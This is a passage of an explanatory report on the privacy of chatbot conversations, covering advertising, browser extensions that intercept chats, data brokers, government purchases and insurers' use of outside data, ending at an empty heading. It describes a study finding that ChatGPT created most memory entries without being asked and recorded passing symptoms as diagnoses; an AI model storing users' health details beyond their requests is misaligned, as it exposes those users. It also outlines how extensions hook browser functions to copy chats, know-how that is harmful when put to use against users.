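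In December 2025 *Adweek* reported that Google was telling advertisers to expect ads in Gemini in 2026. The head of Google's AI laboratory said in January that there were "no plans whatsoever" for them, and in February Google said that it did not use Gemini chats to choose ads. By August, however, Axios counted Google among the companies exploring ads in chatbots. Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads, but says it will explain its reasons if it reconsiders.

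Elon Musk, who controls xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. In February, Christakis found no ads in Grok's chats and no published explanation of how xAI would choose them. He also found a statement that DeepSeek does not use personal data for targeted ads.

### Suppliers and marketing partners

Every company that Christakis studied promises in some form not to sell users' data. All of them still share data with suppliers that host the service, answer support requests or look for abuse. Contracts normally bar suppliers from using the data for their own purposes, and some of this work protects users. But the companies' policies list categories such as "service providers" without saying which of them can read conversations. DeepSeek's transfer of South Korean users' prompts to a cloud company shows that this sharing can include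 conversations.

Users cannot easily opt out of sharing with suppliers, because the service depends on them. Sharing with other products is sometimes optional. For example, Gemini users can disconnect Gmail. X may pass conversations with Grok to xAI, which acquired X in March 2025.

Marketing partners help a company advertise its own products. In February, Christakis recorded OpenAI's statement that it did not share personal data for cross-context behavioural advertising, which means choosing ads on one website based on a person's activity on another. OpenAI reversed this in its April policy, which allows it to share limited data with some marketing partners to promote its own products on other sites. OpenAI acknowledges in the policy that some state laws class this as targeted advertising.

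The data appears to consist of identifiers such as cookie and device IDs. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* quotes a spokesperson saying that OpenAI does not share conversations with marketers. A partner might therefore learn that the Ohio woman's phone belongs to a ChatGPT user, but not that she asked about insulin. The Keyword, a marketing news site, reports that marketing cookies are on by default for free users. These users can opt out in their account settings or through Global Privacy Control, a signal that some browsers send to websites.

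### Investigations

US consumer-protection law bans unfair and deceptive business practices, so regulators can hold companies to their privacy promises. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million for giving customers' health information to Facebook and others for advertising after promising to keep it private. If OpenAI secretly gave chats to advertisers, it would face the same kind of case. The law offers less protection when a company openly changes its terms, as Anthropic did with its terms on using chats for training.

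In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry without alleging that anyone broke the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC began one on social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

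On 12 June 2026, OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of state attorneys general. Its subjects include advertising, user engagement, and the handling of consumer and health data, according to a *Wall Street Journal* list quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that New York served the subpoena and that OpenAI says it is cooperating. The subpoena does not establish that OpenAI misused anyone's chats.

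On 14 October eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI under their laws on unfair and deceptive practices. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, their core allegation is that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Because that allegation is about safety, the lawsuits may not settle whether OpenAI's use of chats for advertising is lawful.

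## Browser extensions, data brokers and government buyers

OpenAI does not give chats to its advertisers, but outsiders can copy them from the user's browser through a browser extension, a small program that adds a feature such as ad blocking. Some extension makers pass what they collect to data brokers, companies that collect personal data from other sources and sell it or access to it. The buyers may include government agencies.

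### How an extension copies a chat

When the woman in Ohio opens ChatGPT in a browser, the page uses two standard functions, fetch() and XMLHttpRequest, to send her question and receive the reply. An extension with permission to alter the pages she visits can replace both functions with versions of its own. Koi, a company that sells software for vetting extensions, found that a free product called Urban VPN Proxy did this in four steps:

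1. The extension watched the user's tabs. When she opened an assistant, it inserted a script written for that service, such as chatgpt.js or claude.js.
2. The script replaced the two functions. The new versions still sent and received data as usual, but they passed everything through the extension's code first.
3. The script picked out the prompts, replies, times and conversation identifiers.
4. Another part of the extension, running in the background, compressed this data and sent it to Urban VPN's servers.

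The chat itself works normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects data only between the browser and the company's server. It stops the operator of a café's Wi-Fi network from reading her question. But the browser has to hold the question in readable form before encrypting it, and the answer after decrypting it, and the replaced functions run at those two moments. A VPN (virtual private network), which routes a user's traffic through another server to hide her IP address, doesn't help either, because it handles data only outside the browser.

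Other extensions read the text off the displayed page, which is simpler. Temporary chat modes and training opt-outs don't block either method, because they only control the copy held by the assistant company.

### Urban VPN and BIScience

In December 2025, Koi reported that it had found the same code in four products from one publisher, each available in both the Chrome and Microsoft Edge stores: Urban VPN Proxy, 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker. The eight listings had just over 8 million users in total, 7.3 million of them for Urban VPN Proxy, though anyone who had installed two of the products would be counted twice. Koi said the code targeted ten assistants and named eight, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

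The products began collecting chats with version 5.5.0, which the publisher released on 9 July 2025. Because browsers install extension updates automatically, someone who had chosen the VPN that spring to hide her location would have started sending her chats to its maker without doing anything. There was no setting to turn the collection off. It continued when the VPN was disconnected, and when the user had disabled an "AI protection" feature that warned against typing personal details into a chatbot.

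Urban Cyber Security, the publisher, is affiliated with BIScience, a data broker that was already collecting browsing histories from millions of people. According to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), BIScience owns the publisher. The privacy policy, updated two weeks before the new code arrived, says that BIScience uses "this raw data" to create insights shared commercially with business partners, and that the company discloses prompts for marketing analytics.

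Koi's evidence is strongest on how the extension collected conversations, because its researchers could read the code and see where it sent the data. They relied mainly on the privacy policy for what happened to the data afterwards. Koi says the publisher sold whole conversations to advertisers, which is a reasonable reading of that policy, but Koi did not identify any buyer or show what one received.

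The company does not appear to have answered Koi in public, and CyberInsider had received no reply to its request for comment when it published. Any defence has to be drawn from the company's own documents. A consent screen during setup mentioned that the extension processed "ChatAI communication". In its policy, the company says it filters out identifiers and does not want to know who its users are, but concedes that it "cannot fully guarantee the removal of all sensitive or personal information".

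The consent is weak for several reasons. People who installed the products before July 2025 never saw the new screen. Those who did could not accept the VPN and refuse the rest, and the screen presented the monitoring as part of their protection. According to Tom's Guide's *This VPN is harvesting your AI conversations*, the publisher also declared in the store listing that it did not sell data to third parties "outside of the approved use cases", or use it for purposes unrelated to the product's main function. Marketing analytics seems unrelated to the main function of a VPN.

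Google's Chrome store rules prohibit transferring user data to data brokers. Yet Urban VPN Proxy carried Google's "Featured" badge, which the store gives only after its staff review an extension. Google removed the badge shortly after Koi's report, and all four products were gone from the Chrome store by 18 December. Microsoft said it was investigating, and the products were gone from the Edge store by 23 December. The stores don't disclose whether they removed the products or the publisher withdrew them.

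The extensions may have returned to the Chrome Web Store. In a thread on a forum for Chrome extension developers (Sharma 2026, *Security Report*), one user complained in February about an Urban VPN Proxy installed from the store, and another wrote in March that Google had quietly restored it. These posts are weak evidence, and the identifier in the first did not match the real extension's. Urban VPN's policy had changed little by spring 2026, when Tom's Guide's *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol* found that it still covered AI prompts and replies. The company's website had a "Do not sell" page explaining how to opt out. Tom's Guide asked the company why it sold users' data and got no reply.

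### Disclosed collection and outright theft

Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes two malicious extensions that researchers discovered in the same month. They had about 600,000 and 300,000 downloads and imitated a legitimate sidebar for using several chatbots. They asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable data" but took complete conversations and the addresses of open tabs, and sent them to the attackers' servers about every 30 minutes. According to The Hacker News (2026), the extensions found the messages by looking for particular elements in the displayed page.

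Urban VPN disclosed its collection in a document few people would read, whereas the makers of the two fake sidebars lied about theirs. The disclosure lets Urban VPN argue in court that its users consented, a defense the sidebars' makers don't have. It matters much less to users, who lose the same conversations either way and wouldn't expect to. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls Urban VPN's practice "technically disclosed", but so far outside what people expect that most would never knowingly agree. The Featured badge didn't help users tell the two kinds of extension apart, because Urban VPN and the larger of the fake sidebars both had one.

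Neither kind of extension is rare. According to ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026), LayerX, another security company, counted at least 82 Chrome extensions, with more than 6.5 million users, whose privacy policies openly allow the sale of users' data. The count covers personal data in general, not only chats. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reported a malicious extension posing as a "ChatGPT Ad Blocker" in March 2026, soon after OpenAI began showing ads. It copied the chat page and sent it to a private channel on the messaging service Discord.

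Some chatbot sites also leak conversations with no extension involved. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the web versions of 42 chatbots, including general ones and others for health, law and education. Like many websites, these can include code from outside analytics and advertising companies. Nine sent those companies the user's exact prompts, and 21 sent the titles of conversations. A title can reveal a lot because it usually summarizes the question. Many sites also sent users' email addresses, which lets the recipient connect the topic to a person.

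### A searchable database of other people's chats

Marketers want this data because customers increasingly ask chatbots what to buy, and brands can't see those exchanges as they can see public reviews. MFour's *The Three Ways to See Inside AI Conversations*, a sales pitch from a market research firm, describes this to brands as a blind spot. Companies now sell estimates of how often people ask about a product. Overall totals would be enough for many marketers, but some sellers offer the conversations themselves.

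Lee Dryburgh, a consultant who advises companies on their visibility in AI answers, ran 205 searches on one such product, a platform that helps brands appear in chatbots' replies. The searches returned about 490 different prompts from at least 435 people, in 20 sensitive categories such as mental health, medical diagnoses, money trouble and immigration status, according to SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages*, which summarises a report he gave to The Register, a technology news site. He was most alarmed by prompts in which healthcare workers had pasted the details of patients who had never used the chatbot or agreed to anything.

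Because Dryburgh searched for sensitive material, his results show that the database contained it but not how common it was. SC Media does not name the platform, so outsiders can't repeat the test or compare it with the seller's account. Dryburgh also works in the same field as the companies he criticises. He says free extensions collected the chats by replacing the browser's functions. This fits what Koi found in Urban VPN's code, but his test doesn't establish where each prompt came from.

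Dryburgh had an earlier dispute with Profound, which sells marketers estimates of chatbot use. According to Mr Branding (2025), a blog that relays reporting by PCMag, Profound said that it never collects data directly and licenses it from panels of consumers who opted in. It also accused Dryburgh of damaging its brand and sent him a cease-and-desist letter. Profound's answer may be accurate, but the panel members' opt-in doesn't mean much if they joined by clicking through a screen like Urban VPN's.

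### Why a hashed name does not hide the user

The platform Dryburgh searched showed buyers a pseudonymous ID for each user, something like "7f3a9c", instead of an account name or email address. These IDs are typically made by hashing, which means running a name through a formula that turns it into a string of characters. The same name always gives the same string, but it is hard to work backwards from the string to the name.

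But hashing changes only the ID attached to a conversation, so if the woman in Ohio pastes in her insurer's letter, her name is still in the text. The hashed ID also links that chat to everything else she has asked. A buyer who identifies her from the letter learns that she asked about insulin without a prescription, even though that question didn't include her name.

A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone without a name. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode. Philippe Golle later estimated the figure at 63%. People mention all three facts when they ask a chatbot about insurance or benefits.

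*Chatbot Confessions* (2026) used software to analyse 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that users had shared through public links, and found that 8,131 of them, about 8%, disclosed private or sensitive data. The rate in private chats might well be higher, since people who share a link have some reason to check the conversation first.

A broker could protect people better by removing names and dates from the text. Software can find email addresses fairly reliably because they follow a pattern. It will have more trouble with a sentence such as "my sister runs the only bakery in town and has just lost a foot to diabetes", which contains no identifier but would let any neighbour work out who she is. Selling only totals, such as the number of people who asked about a brand of insulin pump that month, would protect people much better, and marketers could still answer most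 of their questions.

### What US agencies buy

American agencies can buy some data that they would need a court order to demand. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) binds service providers, and a broker that got its data from an extension usually isn't one. The government argues that buying data on the open market isn't a search, since any other customer could buy it too.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2020 that immigration and border agencies had bought access to phone location data from the company Venntel. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it also bought location data, and that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American portion. In January 2024 Wyden published a letter in which the National Security Agency confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic. The records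 show which computers connected to each other, but not what they sent.

In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had used commercial location data without completing the privacy assessments the law required. One border official had used the data to track co-workers.

All these purchases involved location or traffic records, so they don't show that any agency has bought conversations with AI assistants. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a purchase, because agencies don't have to publish what they buy.

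Government agencies may be able to buy these conversations. SC Media reports that sellers offer access to the chat databases through an API, so a customer's own software could search them. Some publishers also reserve the right to cooperate with governments voluntarily. For example, the privacy policy of Urban Shield, a Firefox extension from the publisher of Urban VPN, allows it to share information to collaborate with law enforcement agencies.

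Police in Ohio could use such a database instead of a reverse prompt warrant. They could search it for people who asked how to buy insulin without a prescription, and no judge or company lawyer would be involved who could object that the request was too broad. They would see only users who had the extension, which might be a small share of the total. If one of these users had pasted in a letter with her name on it, the police could identify her without asking OpenAI.

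### Whether *Chatrie* reaches purchases

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court treated compelled production of location records as a search, but it did not decide whether buying them is also a search.

A defendant could argue that the difference shouldn't matter. If people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in records that a company holds, the company's willingness to sell those records doesn't obviously end that expectation. The argument seems particularly strong for chats taken by an extension, because the user of a VPN extension did far less to share her conversations than Okello Chatrie did to share his location when he switched on Location History.

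The government has two good arguments in its defense. First, it used no legal power to get the data, and a court might find it odd to forbid police to buy what an ordinary company can. Second, since a 1921 case about stolen papers, the Supreme Court has let the government use material that a private person took wrongfully, as long as officials had no part in taking it. An agency that paid a broker to collect particular chats would find it harder to rely on that rule, because a court could treat the broker as acting for the government.

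I think *Chatrie* makes a challenge more likely to succeed, but an agency's lawyers could still advise it to keep buying. Courts may also get few chances to rule, because an agency can use purchased data as a lead and then obtain a warrant for the same chats, without the defendant ever learning about the purchase.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying data from brokers if they would need a court order to get it from the provider. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill because American agencies would have lost access to data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. That description of the market is fair, but it is also a reason to restrict the brokers.

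The bill would have amended the SCA, so its protection for chats might have depended on whether that law covers AI assistants, which is unsettled. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict its own agencies' purchases of sensitive data, including the contents of communications.

### Legal remedies against brokers

American and European regulators have acted against this trade before. The antivirus company Avast collected people's browsing histories, partly through browser extensions that promised to protect their privacy, and sold them through its subsidiary Jumpshot until 2020. In 2024 the FTC required Avast to pay $16.5 million and banned it from selling browsing data for advertising. The same year, the Czech data protection authority fined it 351 million crowns, about €14 million. Avast had described the data as anonymous, but the Czech authority found that buyers could identify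 at least some of the roughly 100 million users.

**In the United States**, no general federal privacy law covers brokers, so the FTC has to rely on the consumer-protection law it used against BetterHelp. Urban VPN's policy appears to contradict its store declaration, which gives the FTC a possible basis for a case. Users can also sue under wiretap laws, which forbid intercepting communications without consent. The federal law allows damages of $10,000 or more per person, and California's allows $5,000 per violation. People who installed the extension before July 2025 would have the best claims, because they never saw the consent screen.

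Nobody can be sure how courts would treat such a claim. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that early rulings on AI tools under California's law have gone both ways. In November 2025, a federal court let *Valencia v. Invoca* proceed against a company whose AI software allegedly recorded calls to a business. The case is only a rough guide to claims about browser extensions, because Invoca supplied its tool to the business, whereas the user installs an extension herself.

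California also lets its residents, but not people in other states, send a single deletion request that goes to every registered data broker. Brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026. The law could cover BIScience but might not cover Urban VPN, because it is aimed at companies that have no direct relationship with the people whose data they sell. A federal rule, in force since April 2025, restricts the sale of Americans' sensitive data in bulk to buyers linked to six countries, including China and Russia. For health data the threshold is 10,000 people, and the rule applies even if the seller has de-identified the data.

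**In the European Union**, the woman in Lyon would have a stronger legal position. Under the GDPR, a chat is still her personal data even if her name is hashed. A screen that offers the VPN and the chat collection as a single choice would hardly meet the regulation's standard for consent, especially for health data. The broker would also normally have to tell her that it holds her data, and she could sue for compensation. Enforcement would be difficult, as it was with DeepSeek, because Urban Cyber Security is a Delaware company and BIScience is Israeli. Avast had its headquarters in Prague, where the Czech authority could easily act against it.

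**In China**, illegally selling personal information is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases. A 2017 interpretation by the country's highest court and highest prosecutors' office sets the threshold for prosecution at 50 items for the content of communications, 500 for health information and 5,000 for most other kinds. Courts could disagree about whether a chat with a machine is a communication, as American lawyers do. The woman in Chengdu could also sue, and the company would have to prove that it was not at fault.

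These penalties haven't ended an illegal trade in personal data in China.

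## Insurance and personal data from outside sources

The companies that sell copied chats pitch them to marketers. Insurers might want them too, since a life insurance applicant may have told a chatbot about an illness she left off the form. Insurers already buy personal data from outside sources, and the best-documented example is data from cars.

### From the car to the premium

Kenn Dahl, who owns a software company near Seattle, had never been responsible for an accident, but his car insurance premium rose by 21% in 2022. Kashmir Hill reported his case in *Automakers Are Sharing Consumers’ Driving Behavior With Insurance Companies* (*The New York Times*, March 2024). An insurance agent told Dahl that his file at LexisNexis, a data broker, was a factor. Dahl asked for a copy and received 258 pages. More than 130 of them detailed 640 trips that he or his wife had taken in their Chevrolet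 Bolt over six months, with times, distances, and any speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration. General Motors (GM), which makes the car, had supplied the data. Eight insurers had asked LexisNexis about Dahl in the previous month.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against GM, the data reached insurers in five steps:

1. Car dealers enrolled buyers in OnStar, GM's connected-car service, and in a feature called Smart Driver. A single button accepted both Smart Driver and maintenance alerts, so a buyer who wanted the alerts had to take both.
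2. Software in the car started with the ignition. It recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and seat belt use, along with the time and place.
3. GM sold driving data to two consumer reporting agencies, companies that compile files on people for insurers, lenders and employers. Its contract with Verisk dated from 2016 and its contract with LexisNexis from 2019. The data came with each driver's name, address and vehicle identification number.
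4. The agencies used the vehicle number to match events to a person, and compiled reports that typically covered six months.
5. Insurers used the reports to refuse or cancel cover or to raise premiums. Many drivers learned about the reports only when an insurer sent them a notice explaining its decision.

GM presented Smart Driver as a game in which drivers earned badges for good habits. Nobody outside the insurance company knows how much of Dahl's 21% premium increase came from his driving data. LexisNexis says insurers use its risk score as one factor among many.

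GM settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in January 2026, GM may not give drivers' data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For the order's full 20 years, GM must get a driver's express consent before collecting or sharing the data, with some exceptions such as emergencies, according to the FTC's announcement. GM can't get that consent through its privacy policy.

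Trade associations for insurers and the data industry asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. They argued that it would harm consumers and reduce competition in usage-based insurance, which sets prices by how people drive. The FTC (2026) replied that GM had misled drivers, and that drivers who want a discount can still send their data directly to an insurer through an app. The reply seems right, because the ban leaves that choice with the driver. After five years, GM can resume sharing the data if drivers consent.

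In October 2026 GM also agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia, Stempel (2026) reports in *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims*. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million. WisBusiness' *GM to pay $220 million for sharing drivers’ private data* (2026) reports the states' allegation that GM's contracts with the brokers named insurance as the purpose. The states also alleged that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 drivers through its app that they were not enrolled. GM later removed those drivers from the program without telling them, and left their data with the brokers and insurers. A separate Texas lawsuit against GM was still under way when Smalley (2026) reported the settlement in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*.

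### Allstate and Arity

Texas has also accused the insurer Allstate of collecting driving data itself. The state alleges that Allstate and its subsidiary Arity gathered location data on over 45 million people, used it to justify higher premiums and sold it to other insurers (Insurance Journal, *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data*, 2025).

Arity allegedly paid app makers millions of dollars to include its tracking code, according to The Record's *Texas sues Allstate, alleging it violated data privacy rights*. The apps included GasBuddy and the family monitoring app Life360. According to Gizmodo's *Texas Sues Allstate for Collecting Driver Data to Raise Premiums*, Arity allegedly used the data to build Drivesight, which gave each person a driving risk score, and ArityIQ, which let other insurers look up an applicant's actual driving while preparing a quote.

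A Texas judge dismissed Allstate and Arity from the case in April 2025 because neither had enough of a presence in the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026) reported that appeals judges seemed divided over Arity in May 2026.

In March 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let drivers in a class action, *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*, pursue claims under federal wiretap law and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to National Law Review's *Massive Win for Plaintiffs* (2026). Allstate had argued that the drivers never alleged that it captured their own data or that their premiums rose. KSL's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers* reports that the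 company says people share data through Arity only after "a clear notice and explicit opt-in process".

The judge would not allow state-law claims in states where Allstate must file its rates with a regulator, but he kept claims that carry damages set by statute, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can’t delete class action over alleged secret app tracking*. Drivers in those states may therefore find it hard to recover a premium increase even if they prove that secret tracking caused it.

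The Arity allegations resemble the Urban VPN case more than GM's conduct does, because people installed products containing Arity's or Urban VPN's code for one purpose while that code allegedly collected data for another.

### Which steps already exist for chats

The cases against GM, Allstate and Arity all concern driving. They are good evidence that insurers will use revealing data from outside sources, but they do not show that any insurer has set a price using conversations with an AI assistant. Koi and Dryburgh both investigated the trade in copied chats, and neither identified an insurer among the buyers.

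| Step | Driving data | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Data tied to a named person | GM supplied names, addresses and vehicle numbers | Partly: a chat may contain a name, but a database may show only pseudonymous IDs |
| A seller | GM, then LexisNexis and Verisk | Yes, for chats copied by browser extensions; assistant companies promise not to sell users' data |
| A score for insurers | LexisNexis's risk score; allegedly Arity's Drivesight | Koi and Dryburgh describe none |
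| A lawful use | Yes in many US states, with consent and notice | Doubtful for health, less so for other subjects |

Life insurers would have serious difficulty matching applicants to chats stored under hashed IDs, because nothing on the application form corresponds to those IDs. They would need a name or email address from the chats themselves. A car insurer, by contrast, already has the applicant's vehicle number, which it can use to find her driving record.

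To set prices from chats, an insurer would also need chats and claims records for a large share of its customers, so it could test whether what people type predicts what they cost to insure. A database that covers only people with certain browser extensions wouldn't include enough of those customers.

However, language models have made it easier to build a score. An insurer could ask one to list any signs of illness in a purchased chat log, without spending years on a statistical model. Insurers therefore seem more likely to use chats first for checking individual applications than for general pricing.

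### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs consumer reports. These include information about a person's character, personal characteristics or way of life that a consumer reporting agency supplies to help decide whether the person gets insurance, credit or a job. A broker that regularly sold chats to insurers for that purpose would probably be a consumer reporting agency.

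The FCRA doesn't ban this trade, because it lets an agency send reports to an insurer that is considering someone's application. But under the law, the woman in Ohio could see her file and dispute errors in it, as Dahl could, and an insurer that charged her more because of the report would have to tell her.

Health information has stronger protection. A consumer reporting agency may not include medical information in a report for insurance unless the person affirmatively consents. The FCRA's definition of medical information includes information from the consumer herself, so it should cover a diagnosis she typed into a chatbot. A question about contesting a speeding ticket would not have this protection.

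The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives weaker protection when a company sells data for a purpose other than insurance. If the company forbids customers to use its marketing database for insurance, it may not count as a consumer reporting agency, and an insurer that used the database anyway might not owe the applicant an FCRA notice. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bring more data brokers under the FCRA, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

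An assistant company that sold chats directly to an insurer would break its promise to users. If the Stored Communications Act applies, the company would also need users' consent to the sale.

### Why HIPAA rarely covers a chat

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on medical privacy, but whether it protects information depends on who holds it. It applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their bills, and companies that handle patient data for any of them. It usually doesn't apply to a company that offers a chatbot to the public.

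If the Ohio woman asks about insulin through an assistant in her clinic's patient app, the company running it for the clinic must normally follow HIPAA, but the law does not apply if she types the same question into her own ChatGPT account. A few states have tried to fill this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires a company outside HIPAA to get a person's signed authorisation before selling that person's health data.

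The Affordable Care Act protects her health insurance better than HIPAA does. Insurers that sell ordinary individual and small-group policies can't refuse her because of diabetes or charge her more for it. They may vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, location and family size, so her chats would be of little use for pricing those policies. Sellers of life, disability, long-term care and short-term health insurance can take her health into account, which gives them the strongest motive to look for a diagnosis.

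### State insurance rules

American states regulate most insurance pricing. Their laws generally forbid "unfairly discriminatory" rates, meaning that an insurer must be able to justify price differences by differences in expected cost. Some states are stricter, such as California, which lets car insurers measure how far customers drive but doesn't let them base prices on how hard customers brake.

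Colorado has the most detailed rules on outside data. A 2021 law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Since 2023, a regulation has required life insurers to document and oversee the outside data and models they use. Colorado extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. Colorado's examples of outside data include social media and purchasing habits, so chats with AI assistants would presumably count.

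Colorado's rules concern discrimination more than privacy. They would probably not stop a life insurer from using a phrase in people's chats if the insurer could show that the phrase predicted early death and did not disadvantage a protected group. The regulator could at least find out about this, though an applicant might not.

### Chats in a disputed claim

An insurer disputing a claim can seek evidence from a customer's chats without a broker or a score. Suppose the woman in Ohio had bought life insurance and left her diabetes off the application. If she died within the first two years, the insurer could normally investigate what she had told it and refuse to pay if she had concealed something important. A chat from before the application mentioning her diagnosis would be strong evidence that she knew. If her family sued for the money, the insurer could seek the chat through discovery.

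An insurer might be able to get a customer's chats without a lawsuit, because home and car policies usually require customers to cooperate with an investigation and hand over relevant records. After a suspicious house fire, an insurer could ask for the owner's chats about the fire or personal debts, and the owner might risk the claim by refusing.

This use is narrower than pricing. It concerns one person and one event, the customer normally knows about the request, and a judge can limit it if the parties go to court. Someone whose premium rises because of bought data may have none of these safeguards.

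### European rules

If the woman in Lyon applied for life insurance, the GDPR's explicit-consent rule for health data would make it very hard for the insurer to use her chats from a data broker.

Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a company that scored insurance applicants from their chats could have to comply with Article 22 even if an insurer's employee signed the final offer.

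The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Developers must check the quality of their data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Insurers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system, and tell applicants that they are using it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a deal EU negotiators reached in May 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027.

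The AI Act's high-risk category does not include car insurance, so it would not cover a European system that priced policies by hard braking. The Act also doesn't forbid insurers from using chats as a source, so the GDPR's consent rules remain the main obstacle.

### China's rule on automated decisions

Article 24 of the PIPL requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and forbids companies from using them to charge people unreasonably different prices. If the woman in Chengdu applied for critical illness insurance, the insurer could argue that charging diabetics more is reasonable because they cost more to insure. She could still demand an explanation of any automated decision that significantly affected her, and could refuse the decision if a machine had made it alone.

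The PIPL's separate-consent rule for health data would probably help her more, because the insurer is not allowed to turn her away for refusing consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. The insurer can plausibly say it needs her medical records, but it would have trouble showing it needs her conversations with Doubao.

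## Steps users can take before and after sending a prompt

Consent rules limit what a company may do with a chat it already holds. Users can also limit what the company holds, how long it keeps the chat and whether their name is attached. Each measure affects only some copies of a chat. For example, deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not remove a copy that a browser extension has already taken.

### Account settings

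Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with the exceptions described earlier. After that, OpenAI should no longer have the chat to hand over under a warrant. Archiving only hides a chat, which OpenAI keeps until the user deletes it. Saved files and memory entries can remain after a chat is deleted, so users need to check for those separately.

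Deletion only helps if it happens before the police or a court orders the company to preserve the data. Even then, people in the United States who expect a lawsuit must keep relevant records, and destroying evidence to obstruct an investigation is a crime. If the woman in Ohio has decided to sue her insurer, deleting the chat about its warning letter could damage her case.

A temporary chat keeps a user's conversation out of training and out of her visible history, but the company may still hold a copy that police can demand. The chat can also draw on existing memories and plugins unless she turns personalisation off at the start, according to OpenAI. If she later saves the chat, her ordinary training setting applies to it, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

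Opting out of training limits one use of a chat but does not delete the stored copy. Police, opponents in a lawsuit and the company's safety reviewers can still access it. Opting out is most useful before the first sensitive conversation, because it doesn't undo earlier training.

Most users probably give an assistant's memory too little attention. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, and ChatGPT had created over 95% of the memory entries without an explicit request. It also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. A user who asked about thirst one hot week might therefore have an entry suggesting diabetes. Switching memory off stops new entries, but she still has to delete the old ones, and the original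 chats remain.

### Accounts with zero data retention

Under a zero data retention agreement, the company doesn't store prompts and replies after it has answered, so it has no text to hand over if it later receives a warrant. OpenAI offers this to "qualifying organizations" that use its API, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, but an ordinary user can't switch it on.

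A user can open a standard OpenAI API account and connect it to a chat program on their computer. According to OpenAI, chats sent this way are not used for training by default, but the company may still store prompts and replies in its abuse-monitoring logs.

Even zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI can exclude particular models, and it keeps images it flags as possible child sexual abuse material. As described earlier, Anthropic makes an exception for its most capable models. Zero retention applies only to the model company, so a user choosing a health app needs to check the app developer's policy too.

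### The browser and the phone

Removing an extension stops it from copying later chats but doesn't undo any sales of data the maker has already made. Someone who needs extensions for other work can keep a separate browser profile with no extensions just for the assistant. Another option is the assistant's phone app, which extensions in a desktop browser can't access.

A strong passcode and a short auto-lock time keep a thief or a curious relative out of the phone. When police in the United States ask to search a phone, declining is often the most useful step, although officers may then get a warrant. The Missouri student convicted over the damaged cars did not decline. None of these steps affects the copy on the company's servers.

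### How automatic redaction works

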